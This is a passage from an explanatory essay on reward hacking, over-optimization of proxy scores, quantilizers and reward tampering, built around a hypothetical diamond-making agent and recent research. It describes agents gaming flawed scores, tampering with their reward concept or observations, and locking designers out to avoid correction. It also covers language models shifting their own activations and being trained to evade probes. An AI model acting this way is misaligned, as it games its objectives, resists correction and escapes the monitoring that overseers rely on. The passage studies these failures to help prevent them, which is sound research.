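where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, further search can't raise this limit. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 37%. They also describe a procedure that achieves a gain of the same order, with $\sqrt{2M}$ in place of $2M$. Taken together, the two results suggest that ten times as much data supports between three and ten times as many candidate answers.

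Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew as the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for plain $\log M$. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better. The pattern also held when a third of the labels were wrong. These fits test the size of the best gain, but not whether it occurs at the theory's recommended amount of search. The theory predicts a plateau beyond that point, so it does not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

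### A model's own features and confidence as rewards

The diamond agent scores plans with a concept inside its own network, not with a separate reward model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to this. They wanted Google's Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, to make fewer false claims. They trained probes, small networks that read a model's activations, to recognize whether Gemma had properly corrected or withdrawn a doubtful claim. The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. They then used the probes' outputs as rewards for 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

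The full system made 58% fewer false claims when it chose the best of 32 corrections. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer mistakes before correction. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model made as many claims as before, so it hadn't become evasive. Choosing among more corrections kept helping up to 256, the largest number tested.

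A concept read from a network's internals can withstand some optimization. But Prasad and colleagues took precautions. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training couldn't change the activations that the reward depended on, and a separate check required the text to be readable and on topic. They think it plausible that more optimization would change the result. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a mistake that the probes had learned from Gemini would have counted as a success.

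Rewards without a frozen copy have done worse. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 17,000 mathematics problems without telling it the answers. In one version, the model answered each problem several times and was rewarded for its most common answer. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five such rewards and tuned each one, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps.

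The failures differed with the reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability. When it was average certainty per word, the model repeated itself. He and colleagues prove that rewarding the most common answer eventually makes the model give that answer every time, provided that it stays the most common and each update makes it more likely. Under those conditions, a model that starts out giving a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 35% of the time ends up always giving the wrong one. Training changes the confidence that the reward measures, so these failures are closer to activation steering than to misclassification.

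Other results are more favourable. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from rewarding only confidence, and *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) uses a robot policy's confidence as part of its reward, along with a signal for completing subgoals. The results of He and colleagues suggest why such gains can be real. Training on 128 problems or fewer never caused a collapse, and in runs of equal length the model moved much less from its starting point than with 512. On programming problems, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a limit on KL divergence slowed the decline but did not fully prevent it.

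How a method uses the score also matters. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) compares two ways of rewarding a model's certainty. Adjusting the model's weights directly to increase certainty briefly improved accuracy, then ruined the model. Training stayed stable when the model wrote several answers and certainty only determined how much each one counted relative to the others. This resembles the maze experiments with world models, where following the gradient exploited errors that sampling mostly missed.

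### Training against a score and planning against it

Most of these experiments train a model against a score, whereas the diamond agent plans against one. Training makes behaviour that scored well more common, and afterwards the model acts without using the score. It can learn bad habits only from mistakes in the score that its own attempts ran into during training. A planner uses the score at every decision, so it can discover a mistake in a situation that never came up in training. But a planner's habits don't change, and if the designers repair its concept, the repair takes effect at the next decision.

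The difference is smaller if training gives the agent detailed information about the score. In the debate about counterfeit money, the side that expected the agent to print banknotes imagined a scoring network that slightly overrates blue diamonds. Training against that network would give the agent a general preference for blue, and if it later found blue paint, it might start painting its diamonds.

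Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simple form of planning, so Gao and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison between planning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold score. When the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. KL divergence therefore doesn't measure search pressure on the same scale across methods, and a limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

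### Picking the best of ten thousand faces

A participant in the same debate proposed a thought experiment in which a program generates 10,000 pictures of faces and a classifier picks the five it scores as most face-like. The participant bet that all five would still be faces, even if the classifier was easy to fool. Searching directly for the image that maximizes the classifier's output would instead produce a meaningless pattern. By analogy, an agent that considers only plausible plans might be able to use a flawed concept safely.

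The bet depends on how often the generator produces an image that fools the classifier. If a fraction $f$ of its images fool the classifier, the chance that at least one of $n$ images does is $1-(1-f)^n$, which is at most $nf$. If $f$ is one in a billion, the chance among 10,000 images is at most one in 100,000. If $f$ is one in 10,000, the chance is about 63%.

Experiments with text support half of the argument. Sampling keeps out bizarre candidates, but it can let through ordinary-looking ones that the proxy overrates. Kwa and colleagues used an optimization method to search directly for text with a high reward. The chat model would have written the best text they found about once in $10^{582}$ attempts, which makes it about as improbable as a string of random word fragments, so no practical amount of sampling would find it. But Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell under best-of-$n$ too,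 where every candidate was an answer that the language model had written in the ordinary way. Similarly, a picture can look exactly like a face and still be a poor likeness of the person it was meant to show.

Critics of the analogy replied that a stronger planner would generate more unusual candidates. Generating typical faces is easy because a typical face is all that anyone wants from the program. A planner with a difficult task may need a plan that nobody has tried before, and it can't find one if it is restricted to typical plans. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish images if a classifier steered it towards faces. The participant who made the bet conceded that if training rewards the generator for high classifier scores, it will learn to produce images that the classifier misclassifies.

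Another participant answered that a planner can become more original by retraining on the plans it has imagined, and that its designers can improve the scoring network at the same time. It is not known whether the scoring network would keep up. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, and that its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This counts against the idea that more capable generators always exploit a score more. However, they compared only two sizes, and both models had learned to imitate human answers, so the larger one may have been better at imitation without being more original.

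### Quantilizers

Sampling can also come with a guarantee. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer that limits its own search pressure. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as what human traders would do. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities from the original distribution.

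If $\gamma(a)$ is the trusted probability of action $a$, the quantilizer chooses $a$ with probability at most $\gamma(a)/q$. For any cost that is never negative, its expected cost is then

$$\sum_a P(a)\,\text{cost}(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,\text{cost}(a).$$

The designers only need to be confident that the cost is low on average under the trusted distribution. They don't have to know what the cost is or which actions incur it.

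Suppose the diamond agent draws its plans from those the laboratory's technicians would propose. The plans' true yields are normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The scores are accurate except for one plan in 10,000, which would wreck the laboratory and lose 1,000 diamonds. In the worst case, all of these destructive plans have very high scores.

| Fraction $q$ | Average yield of the sound plans | Highest chance of a wreck | Highest expected cost |
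|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% (copying the technicians) | 20 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 27 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 31 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 10% | 100 |

A maximizer with the same list of plans would wreck the laboratory every time. The best guarantee in the table is at 10%, where the agent can expect about 26 diamonds after losses. Going from 10% to 1% adds 4 diamonds to the yield but up to 9 to the expected loss. If the scores were accurate for every plan, caution would only reduce the yield, since the best of a million plans would yield about 40 diamonds.

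The cap also applies to good plans. If the technicians would propose a brilliant new synthesis once in a billion plans, a quantilizer at 1% will choose it at most once in ten million. The same limit protects against Liemonds if the technicians would rarely propose making them.

One forum critic called quantilizers a failure because choosing from the top 1% of plans takes only about 6.6 bits of selection. That makes a quantilizer roughly as powerful as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its plan in 6.6 bits, using a code based on the trusted distribution. The comparison of power is about right, but a quantilizer can still be useful. The technicians' plans already contain a great deal of knowledge, and for many tasks a result as good as their best one in a hundred is enough.

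Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as before, but a limit on KL divergence does not. Suppose an answer gets a score 10,000 points too high, and the original model would give it once in a trillion attempts. A new model that gives it once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, but its average score is 10 points higher. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the scores are heavy-tailed, some model can reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence. A quantilizer at 1% has a much larger KL divergence, 4.6 nats, but it could give that answer at most once in ten billion attempts.

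The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If it quantilizes each of three successive steps at 10%, it can make a disastrous sequence of steps a thousand times as likely as the technicians would. The designers can avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans, but then they need a trusted distribution of such plans. For a project that takes years, there may be too few records of people carrying them out.

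## When the planner raises the concept's activation directly

None of the laboratory's technicians is likely to propose rewiring the diamond concept, so a quantilizer, which seldom picks plans they would rarely propose, is unlikely to choose it. A planner without that limit may well consider it, because altering the concept's reading scored highest of the diamond agent's four plans.

A planner can raise the concept's activation directly in two ways. One is tampering, where it picks a plan because carrying it out will change the agent or its surroundings so that the concept activates strongly later, for instance by editing the concept's network or feeding it false images. The other is drift, where the planner's thoughts move towards whatever activates the concept without describing a better outcome. Drift happens while the planner is still comparing plans, so it can raise a plan's score before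 the agent has done anything.

For an example of drift, suppose the agent is considering leaving the laboratory switched off. It correctly predicts no diamonds, so the concept's activation should be 0. But the network is also representing a jeweller's window, which raises the activation to 30. If the planner records 30 as the plan's score, it will prefer leaving the laboratory off to mining, which scores 10. The prediction was right, and the concept would have scored the predicted laboratory correctly if the network had represented nothing else, so the whole 30 counts as activation steering. If the planner had instead predicted that the idle laboratory would fill with diamonds, the error would be a misprediction.

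Drift is harmless if it raises every plan's score equally, or if the planner keeps track of what caused the reading. For example, someone who pictures a beach while filling in a tax return doesn't usually conclude that tax returns are pleasant.

### Graders in the world and graders in the head

The forum dispute about graders in the physical world and graders in the agent's head depends on a similar difference. The critic accepted that a planner could fool either kind, but saw no connection between fooling a grader in the head and either open-ended tasks or dangerous actions.

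The post's author disagreed about open-ended tasks. More can happen in them, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with plan length, so the grader has far more chances to make a mistake. Constructing a video game position that makes a human judge write down an absurdly high number is probably much harder than constructing a real situation that does so by playing on the judge's insecurities.

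The author later clarified that the warning applied only to planners that optimize mainly or solely for the grader's output. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has a grader but isn't such a planner, while someone whose only aim in life was to find the plan they would rate as most fun would be. The diamond agent is closer to the second person, because it searches for the highest score it can find.

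A plan whose description alone corrupts its evaluator is harder to classify. Suppose a panel of people with powerful computers spends 5,000 years judging how many diamonds a plan would produce. The post's author argued that some long plan would impair the panel as they studied it, making them stop early and write down a huge number. A commenter proposed that the panel spend the first 4,999 years improving themselves and their AI helpers without looking at the plan, and return an error if they still didn't feel safe. The author replied that a planner would defeat any panel whose grading of plans wasn't perfectly robust.

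Reading the plan has changed the panel, though this isn't tampering in the usual sense because the agent hasn't carried out the plan. If the panel in its normal state would have counted no diamonds in the predicted outcome, the whole score comes from activation steering. Reading a strange description doesn't alter a network with fixed weights, so if the description is accurate and the network still scores it too high, the error is a misclassification.

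The designers can't detect the corruption by showing the same plan to an untouched copy of the panel, because the plan would corrupt the copy too. They could instead show the copy only the predicted outcome, in a standard form such as a list of stones with their chemistry, which would leave the planner much less freedom to choose its words. Nobody has produced a plan that corrupts a careful panel. People argue that one exists because the number of possible plans is enormous, but even if one does, a planner would still have to find it.

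### Using the concept instead of predicting its reading

Researchers often call tampering with a reward signal "wireheading". In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) traces the idea to a 1954 experiment in which rats could push a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. The rats soon pressed the bar so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep.

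Current-concept evaluation removes the most direct reason for a planner to do the same. A forum essay explains why with the philosophical distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the word to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. Similarly, an agent can use the function in its scoring module to judge the future, or it can try to maximize the output of whatever function is in the module. Only the second kind of agent gains by replacing that function.

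The diamond agent's plan to alter its concept's reading shows the difference between mentioning a concept and using it. A planner that mentions the concept predicts the edited network's output and records 1,000, while one that uses it applies the current concept to the predicted laboratory and records 0.

Both planners correctly predict that the edit would work, and they can have identical world models and concepts. The designers therefore don't need to forbid tampering or deceive the agent into thinking it's impossible. The essay argues against such patches because the agent would still have an incentive to get around them.

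Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the rule formally. They suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet the problem, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and let $R(S_t;\Theta)$ be the reward for that state under the settings $\Theta$ of the agent's reward function. A standard agent planning at time $k$ maximizes

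$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings in force at each future time. With current-concept evaluation it maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

instead. The only change is from $\Theta_t$ to $\Theta_k$. An agent at time $k$ can still affect $\Theta_t$, but it is too late to affect $\Theta_k$.

### Rocks and diamonds in a gridworld

Everitt and colleagues compare three agents in a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. An agent pushes the stones around by walking into them, and its reward at each step is

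$$\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, which means setting $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ to $+1$ and $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ to $-1$. The game starts with the wrong settings, so the agent gets rewards for rocks. A human user stands in one square and corrects both settings if the agent passes through it. Two other squares hold switches that each flip one setting when the agent steps on them.

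A standard agent sets both switches to $+1$ and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it gets a reward of 2 at each step, while the designers would have given it 0.

An agent that always plans with its current settings won't do this, but its plans can change when its settings do. It might push rocks into the goal area, then, after the user corrects it, push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. When planning, a time-inconsistency-considering agent predicts that its later self will follow whatever settings it has by then. A time-inconsistency-ignoring agent plans as if it would follow its current settings to the end.

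| Agent | What it does about the settings | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Time-inconsistency-considering | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Time-inconsistency-ignoring | Leaves the switches alone and doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

These results describe agents that plan optimally, and Everitt and colleagues derived them from the rules of the game without training any agents.

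The considering agent doesn't wirehead, but it protects the wrong goal. If it let the user correct its settings, it would later stop collecting rocks, which it judges to be a loss by its present settings. The diamond laboratory could have the same problem. Suppose the agent makes 100 imitation stones a day, and the designers plan to repair its concept on Friday, after which it would make 10 real diamonds a day. By its present concept, the repair would reduce its output by 90 stones a day, so it has a reason to lock the designers out.

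The ignoring agent is indifferent to meeting the user, and it collects diamonds because its route takes it past the user. If the user had been in a distant corner, the agent would have kept collecting rocks. It also has no incentive to protect its settings from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues say the better choice depends on whether designers care more about preventing such changes or about being able to correct the agent.

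Ordinary learning algorithms may already tend toward one or the other. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions an agent actually goes on to take, are naturally time-inconsistency-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will always take the best available action from then on, may be naturally time-inconsistency-ignoring.

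### When the incentive to tamper disappears

To find out when an agent has a reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent can have a reason to change its future settings only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through those settings, to the reward it is maximizing now. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no such path, assuming its reward function is private and state-based. A private reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and a state-based one scores the state of the world, not the settings of future reward functions.

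For an agent that considers time-inconsistency, we must also assume that its settings carry no information about how the world will behave. The agent may then still have a reason to keep its settings as they are, but no other reason to influence them.

The assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. A graphite dealer might read the agent's code and offer better terms to an agent with a more cooperative goal. The agent could then gain by changing its goal. A considering agent might also change a setting just to see the user's reaction, if that reaction would reveal something useful about the laboratory.

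The state-based assumption is easy to satisfy with a hand-written formula but harder to satisfy with a learned concept. As a speculative example, suppose that during training the agent's diamond detector always read high when there were diamonds on the bench. The network may then learn a concept that responds partly to diamonds and partly to high readings. Even the unedited concept would give points to a future with an empty bench and a tampered detector. The planner would be following current-concept evaluation correctly, but the concept would misclassify that future. The designers could try to correct this with labelled examples of tampering.

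### Fake diamonds on the camera lens

An agent can also falsify its concept's inputs without changing the concept itself. In 2011, Ring and Orseau imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose what it observes. As Hibbard recounts, they showed that reinforcement learning agents would use it to get more reward.

Everitt and colleagues built a version of this into their gridworld. The agent can see only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Using the current reward function doesn't help, because the function hasn't changed and correctly counts the diamonds in the agent's view.

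In principle, a reward function that takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations as input could prevent this. In the gridworld, it could reward the agent only for moving one step up, one step right, and then stopping, which is the best way to collect the diamond. But anyone who knew the right actions in advance could program them directly.

Hibbard's solution scores what the agent believes about the world instead of its latest observation. The gridworld agent sees the diamond's real position before it tapes anything to the lens. A good world model will remember that position, because the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake diamond and will then see the real squares again. A score based on these beliefs doesn't rise when the agent adds fake diamonds.

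Hibbard compares this to not becoming a methamphetamine addict. Hibbard's world model predicts that addiction would change future motives, and his present motives include health and family. But people who can make the same prediction do sometimes become addicted, so the comparison illustrates how the rule should work but is weaker evidence that a mind will follow it.

The reward function must also decode the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can gain reward from beliefs that the function decodes wrongly, much as it gains from Liemonds. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a world model that represents 90% confidence in one state and 10% in another as $(0.9, 0.1)$. A retrained model might represent the same beliefs as $(0.1, 0.9)$. An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that considers time-inconsistency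 may therefore resist changes to its world model.

The beliefs also have to include the facts that matter. A world model learns to track things that affect its future observations, so if the agent puts its stones in a vault that nobody will ever open, training does little to make the model track whether they are diamonds. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function can encourage the agent to open the vault by giving reward only when the evidence is clear.

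All this depends on the world model representing the delusion correctly. Hibbard accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters, such as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair point about priorities, but an agent that enters a delusion box without recognizing it may never see evidence of its mistake.

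### Concepts that depend on people

Current-concept evaluation works when the designers have a function they can put inside the agent. The use-and-mention essay calls this case the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when they can't write such a function, for instance because they want the agent to satisfy a person. The agent might then make the person easier to satisfy. A member of the team behind the gridworld analysis later matched the easy problem to tampering with the reward function and the hard one to tampering with the human feedback that trains that function.

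The diamond agent faces the hard problem if its designers retrain its concept every week on a technician's verdicts. If the agent takes "diamond" to mean whatever the technician will accept next week, it can raise its score by persuading the technician to accept glass. Keeping this week's concept removes that incentive, but also stops the agent from planning for the corrections it needs.

Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent treats the intended goal as a fixed but unknown fact, and the technician's verdicts only as evidence about it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the designers count coated drill bits as diamonds. It expects the technician to say yes 90% of the time if they do, and 10% of the time if they don't. The two answers are then equally likely, and a yes would raise its estimate to 90% while a no would lower it to 10%. Its average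 estimate after asking is still 50%, so it can't plan to become more confident that drill bits count. If it knows that the technician would say yes under pressure either way, getting a yes that way leaves its estimate at 50%.

The designers must supply the 90% and the 10%, since the intended goal never appears in the agent's data. If they forget to allow for pressure, the agent will believe a yes that it caused by accident. It may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It still has an incentive to gather information, which could lead it to interrogate the technician harshly.

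Another method is to predict what the technician would have said if the agent had followed some harmless routine, and to use that verdict. Nobody has to specify in advance how verdicts relate to the intended goal, because the agent can learn how the technician responds. But the agent may ignore a real correction if the technician wouldn't have made it under the harmless routine.

The use-and-mention essay also gives a case where an agent can influence a goal that nobody can edit. Suppose the goal is to do what an imaginary society would decide after deliberating under ideal conditions. The society's decision is fixed, but the agent can't compute it and has to reason about it instead. The agent might conclude that the society would simulate the real world, including an exact copy of the agent, and that the copy could break out and take over the deliberations. Because the agent and its copy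 make the same choices, the agent would make it true that the society chooses goals that are easy to satisfy if it decided to take over.

A diamond agent could have the same problem if its designers defined a diamond as whatever an ideal chemist would call one after unlimited study, and that chemist would consult a copy of the agent. The essay suggests that the agent should ignore any effect of its choices on its estimate of its own goal, and act as if it could influence only the real world. This resembles causal decision theory, which judges an action by its causal effects and ignores what the choice implies about copies elsewhere. The essay warns that the picture is too tidy and probably wrong somewhere.

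### Whether training would produce a tampering planner

One commenter on that essay argued that both problems rest on a mistaken view of reinforcement learning. Reward changes the network during training, but this doesn't mean reward becomes the network's goal. An agent rewarded for making diamonds may come to value diamonds, and then it has no reason to take over the reward signal.

The essay agrees that reinforcement learning agents don't by definition try to control their reward, but argues that training can't discourage them from doing so. While the signal is accurate, an agent that aims at diamonds and an equally capable agent that aims at the signal earn the same reward. When the signal is wrong, the agent that aims at the signal earns more, so feedback from the signal never favours the agent that aims at diamonds.

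The commenter replied that the order of learning could matter. If an agent learns to value diamonds first and discovers only later that it has a reward signal, its existing motives may already earn nearly full reward, so training would do little to build a new motive. The author tentatively disagreed, because theoretical work on large networks suggests that the effect of each piece of training data depends little on when it arrives. Brown and Young's maze agents offer some evidence that order matters, since they kept valuing features of their first goal. However, these agents were small and had no reward signal to tamper with.

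### Activations that language models can shift

Drift requires a network to raise an activation by representing something other than the outcome it is supposed to score. Several recent experiments test whether language models can shift their own activations, and a few closely resemble this case.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked nine Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the activations on the sentence matched the pattern for that word. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising Claude Opus 4.1 a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to telling it to do so.

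Lindsey also tried prompts that mentioned the word without asking the model to think about it, such as "I often think about aquariums". Changing these prompts from positive to negative made much less difference, or none. In Opus 4.1, the word's representation faded before the network's final layer, so it had practically no effect on the text. Lindsey suggests that the models may use much of the same machinery as when they talk about a word, and that the effect may not require awareness of their internal states.

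Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that models can also do work on request that doesn't appear in their output. They built a tool that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to output, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" topped the list midway through the word "crookedly". When it was asked to work out $3^2-2$ while copying the same sentence, the list showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

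The target words almost never appeared without an instruction. Telling a model to ignore something made that thing appear more often than giving no instruction, as when people try not to think of a white bear. Just mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as asking the model to focus on it. For the diamond agent, this suggests that a plan's description could raise the concept's reading by containing the word "diamond", even if the planner isn't trying to raise it.

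The words on such a list typically account for only 6–7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept. But when the researchers swapped the part these words account for with the matching part of another concept, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. They also report that instructions like these can't alter the rest of the model's representation of a text. Designers might therefore reduce drift by reading the diamond concept from the part that instructions can't change. However, that part may be less useful for judging plans, because the model's deliberate reasoning seems to depend on the part that instructions can change.

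### Raising a score from feedback

In these experiments, the prompt named the concept. A planner that drifted towards high scores might have only the scores to learn from. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, using a method based on neurofeedback, in which people learn to control a measurement of their own brain activity. They chose a direction in a model's activation space and showed the model up to 256 example sentences, each labelled high or low according to the model's activations in that direction. The model then had to make its activations match a given label, either by writing a new sentence or by shifting its activations on a sentence the researchers supplied.

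The models could often do both, but the effect was much smaller with a supplied sentence. They did best with a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour, and fairly well with directions along which their activations varied a lot. The directions they could control made up only a small part of the activation space.

A model that writes its own sentence can succeed without controlling anything inside itself. If the examples with high labels are about helping people, it can write another sentence about helping people. Lindsey points out that supplying the sentence doesn't fully solve this, because the model may still be preparing to write one about helping people when the researchers put in a different one.

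Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed the examples. They told four models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each turn, without explaining that the score came from the models' activations. In some sessions the score went up when the activations looked more positive, moral or truthful, in others it went up when they looked less so, and in the rest it was random. If the models could control their activations, the activations should have diverged between sessions with opposite scoring rules.

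The models did so significantly in 45 of 120 tests. Half of the 120 tests measured activations, and half measured the model's own judgement of the sentence. Most of the successes came from one sentiment dataset. Every effect was below 0.5 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.5 means that a random result from the group rewarded for high activations is higher than one from the group rewarded for low activations about 64% of the time, versus 50% with no effect. Aoki and colleagues concluded that the models showed no reliable control.

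Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They used 42 measurements of a model's activations, most chosen to be hard to guess from the text. They set the scale so that 100 points covered nearly the whole range for ordinary sentences. Five models wrote sentences to raise or lower these scores, sometimes for their own activations and sometimes for another model's.

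Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, after correcting for changes that also happened with random scores. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts. They had learned which sentences shifted the scores, and access to their own activations gave them no detectable advantage.

Baldelli and colleagues then kept the sentence the same, so the models could change their scores only by processing it differently. Seven of ten models showed no control. After 30 turns, the other three scored 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points higher when trying to raise the score than when trying to lower it. For the two Qwen models among them, explaining how the score worked made no difference.

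A shift of this size could change the planner's choice only when plans have nearly equal scores. If drift never changed a plan's score by more than 2 points, the planner could lose at most 4 points by choosing the wrong plan, for the same reason that the loss from mispredictions is limited. But 1.8 is an average over many sentences and measurements, and a planner that compares many plans will favour those with unusually large shifts.

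### From shifting an activation to seeking a high score

In all these experiments, a researcher told the model to change its activations, promised it a reward for doing so, or asked it to maximize a score. The results show that some models can change their activations to a limited extent, but not that a planner would start doing so while choosing between plans.

Researchers could test for this in a planner that scores plans with its own concept by recording the concept's reading during planning, then giving only the predicted outcome to a frozen copy of the network and recording the copy's reading. The first reading minus the second is $s(p)-c(\hat w)$, the part of the score that comes from activation steering. If this difference grew as the planner searched harder, and was largest for the plans it chose, that would be good evidence of drift. This still wouldn't show that the planner was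 seeking high readings, because any planner that picks the highest score will favour plans whose scores happen to be too high.

Language models that grade their own work are the closest practical case. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that several training methods now use a model's own assessments, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes its answers to produce training data. A model that helps set its own reward could learn ways of writing that raise its grades without improving its answers. These habits would be much harder to spot than a robot walking over to a switch, and the model wouldn't have to plan them. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on a model's own confidence was enough to cause a similar failure.

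Training can also give models much stronger control over their activations than a conversation does. In 2025 work cited by Baldelli and colleagues, McGuinness and colleagues trained models to hide harmless concepts from probes that read their activations. The models also evaded probes that weren't used in training. Animals and people can learn to control single neurons, but Ji-An and colleagues note that such experiments usually last hours or days, long enough for connections in the brain to change. The language models in the feedback experiments had only one conversation, and their weights stayed fixed.

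## Whether a planner that understands itself would avoid these errors

Most remedies for these errors come from engineers, who limit the planner's search, mark down its uncertain predictions, or decide which version of the concept is used to score the future. People often take such precautions for themselves. Someone who makes rash decisions late at night can learn to wait until morning to decide. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Charles Foster, who took part in the debate over Turner's essays, argue that an AI able to reason about its own planning would take similar precautions.

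### Choosing how to search

In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner (2022) uses the example of a diamond-making AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The agent chooses plans for the diamonds it expects from them. A high score has no appeal of its own.
2. The agent can predict the results of its own thinking as well as those of its laboratory work. It can foresee that if it compared every possible plan and took the top scorer, it would probably get a plan with a false score.
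3. The agent decides how to search, including what to think about next and when to stop.
4. It therefore avoids the exhaustive search, because it expects more diamonds from other ways of planning.

Turner imagines the agent deciding what to think about next. It could work on its synthesis methods or look at plans that involve simulating a hostile superintelligence that might trick it into believing that the simulation makes lots of diamonds. It predicts that the simulation plans would produce few diamonds, so it works on synthesis.

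Foster made the same point by writing out the steps of a program that searches exhaustively. The program predicts what would happen if it carried out each plan, but not what would happen if it generated plans by exhaustive search. An agent that also predicted the latter would discard exhaustive search, just as it discards a bad plan. Foster thought that a future language model might need only to read an article about the optimizer's curse to do this.

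To see what the agent would have to know, suppose the true yields of its plans are normally distributed with a mean of 20 diamonds and a standard deviation of 4. The scores are accurate except for one plan in a million, which scores 1,000 and yields nothing.

| Plans compared | Yield if the search meets no false score | Chance of choosing a plan with a false score | Expected real yield |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
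| 100 | 30 | 0.01% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 1% | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 39 | 63% | 15 |

An agent that knew the figures would choose the search with ten thousand plans over the other two. It only needs to know roughly how common false scores are, not which plans have them. This is a much weaker requirement than a score without mistakes, which Turner considers unattainable. He gave about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader able to withstand an equally intelligent planner.

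### Optimizing a grader and acting on a value

The first premise excludes some agents. Turner calls an agent a grader-optimizer if a grader's output is the main or only thing it optimizes. A person choosing a day out with their brother isn't one if they want a fun day and use their judgement only to find it. If they hear of a brochure so well written that every outing in it sounds wonderful, even the dull ones, they have no reason to look for ideas there. Someone who only wanted to find the plan that sounds most fun would start with the brochure, even if they expected a boring day.

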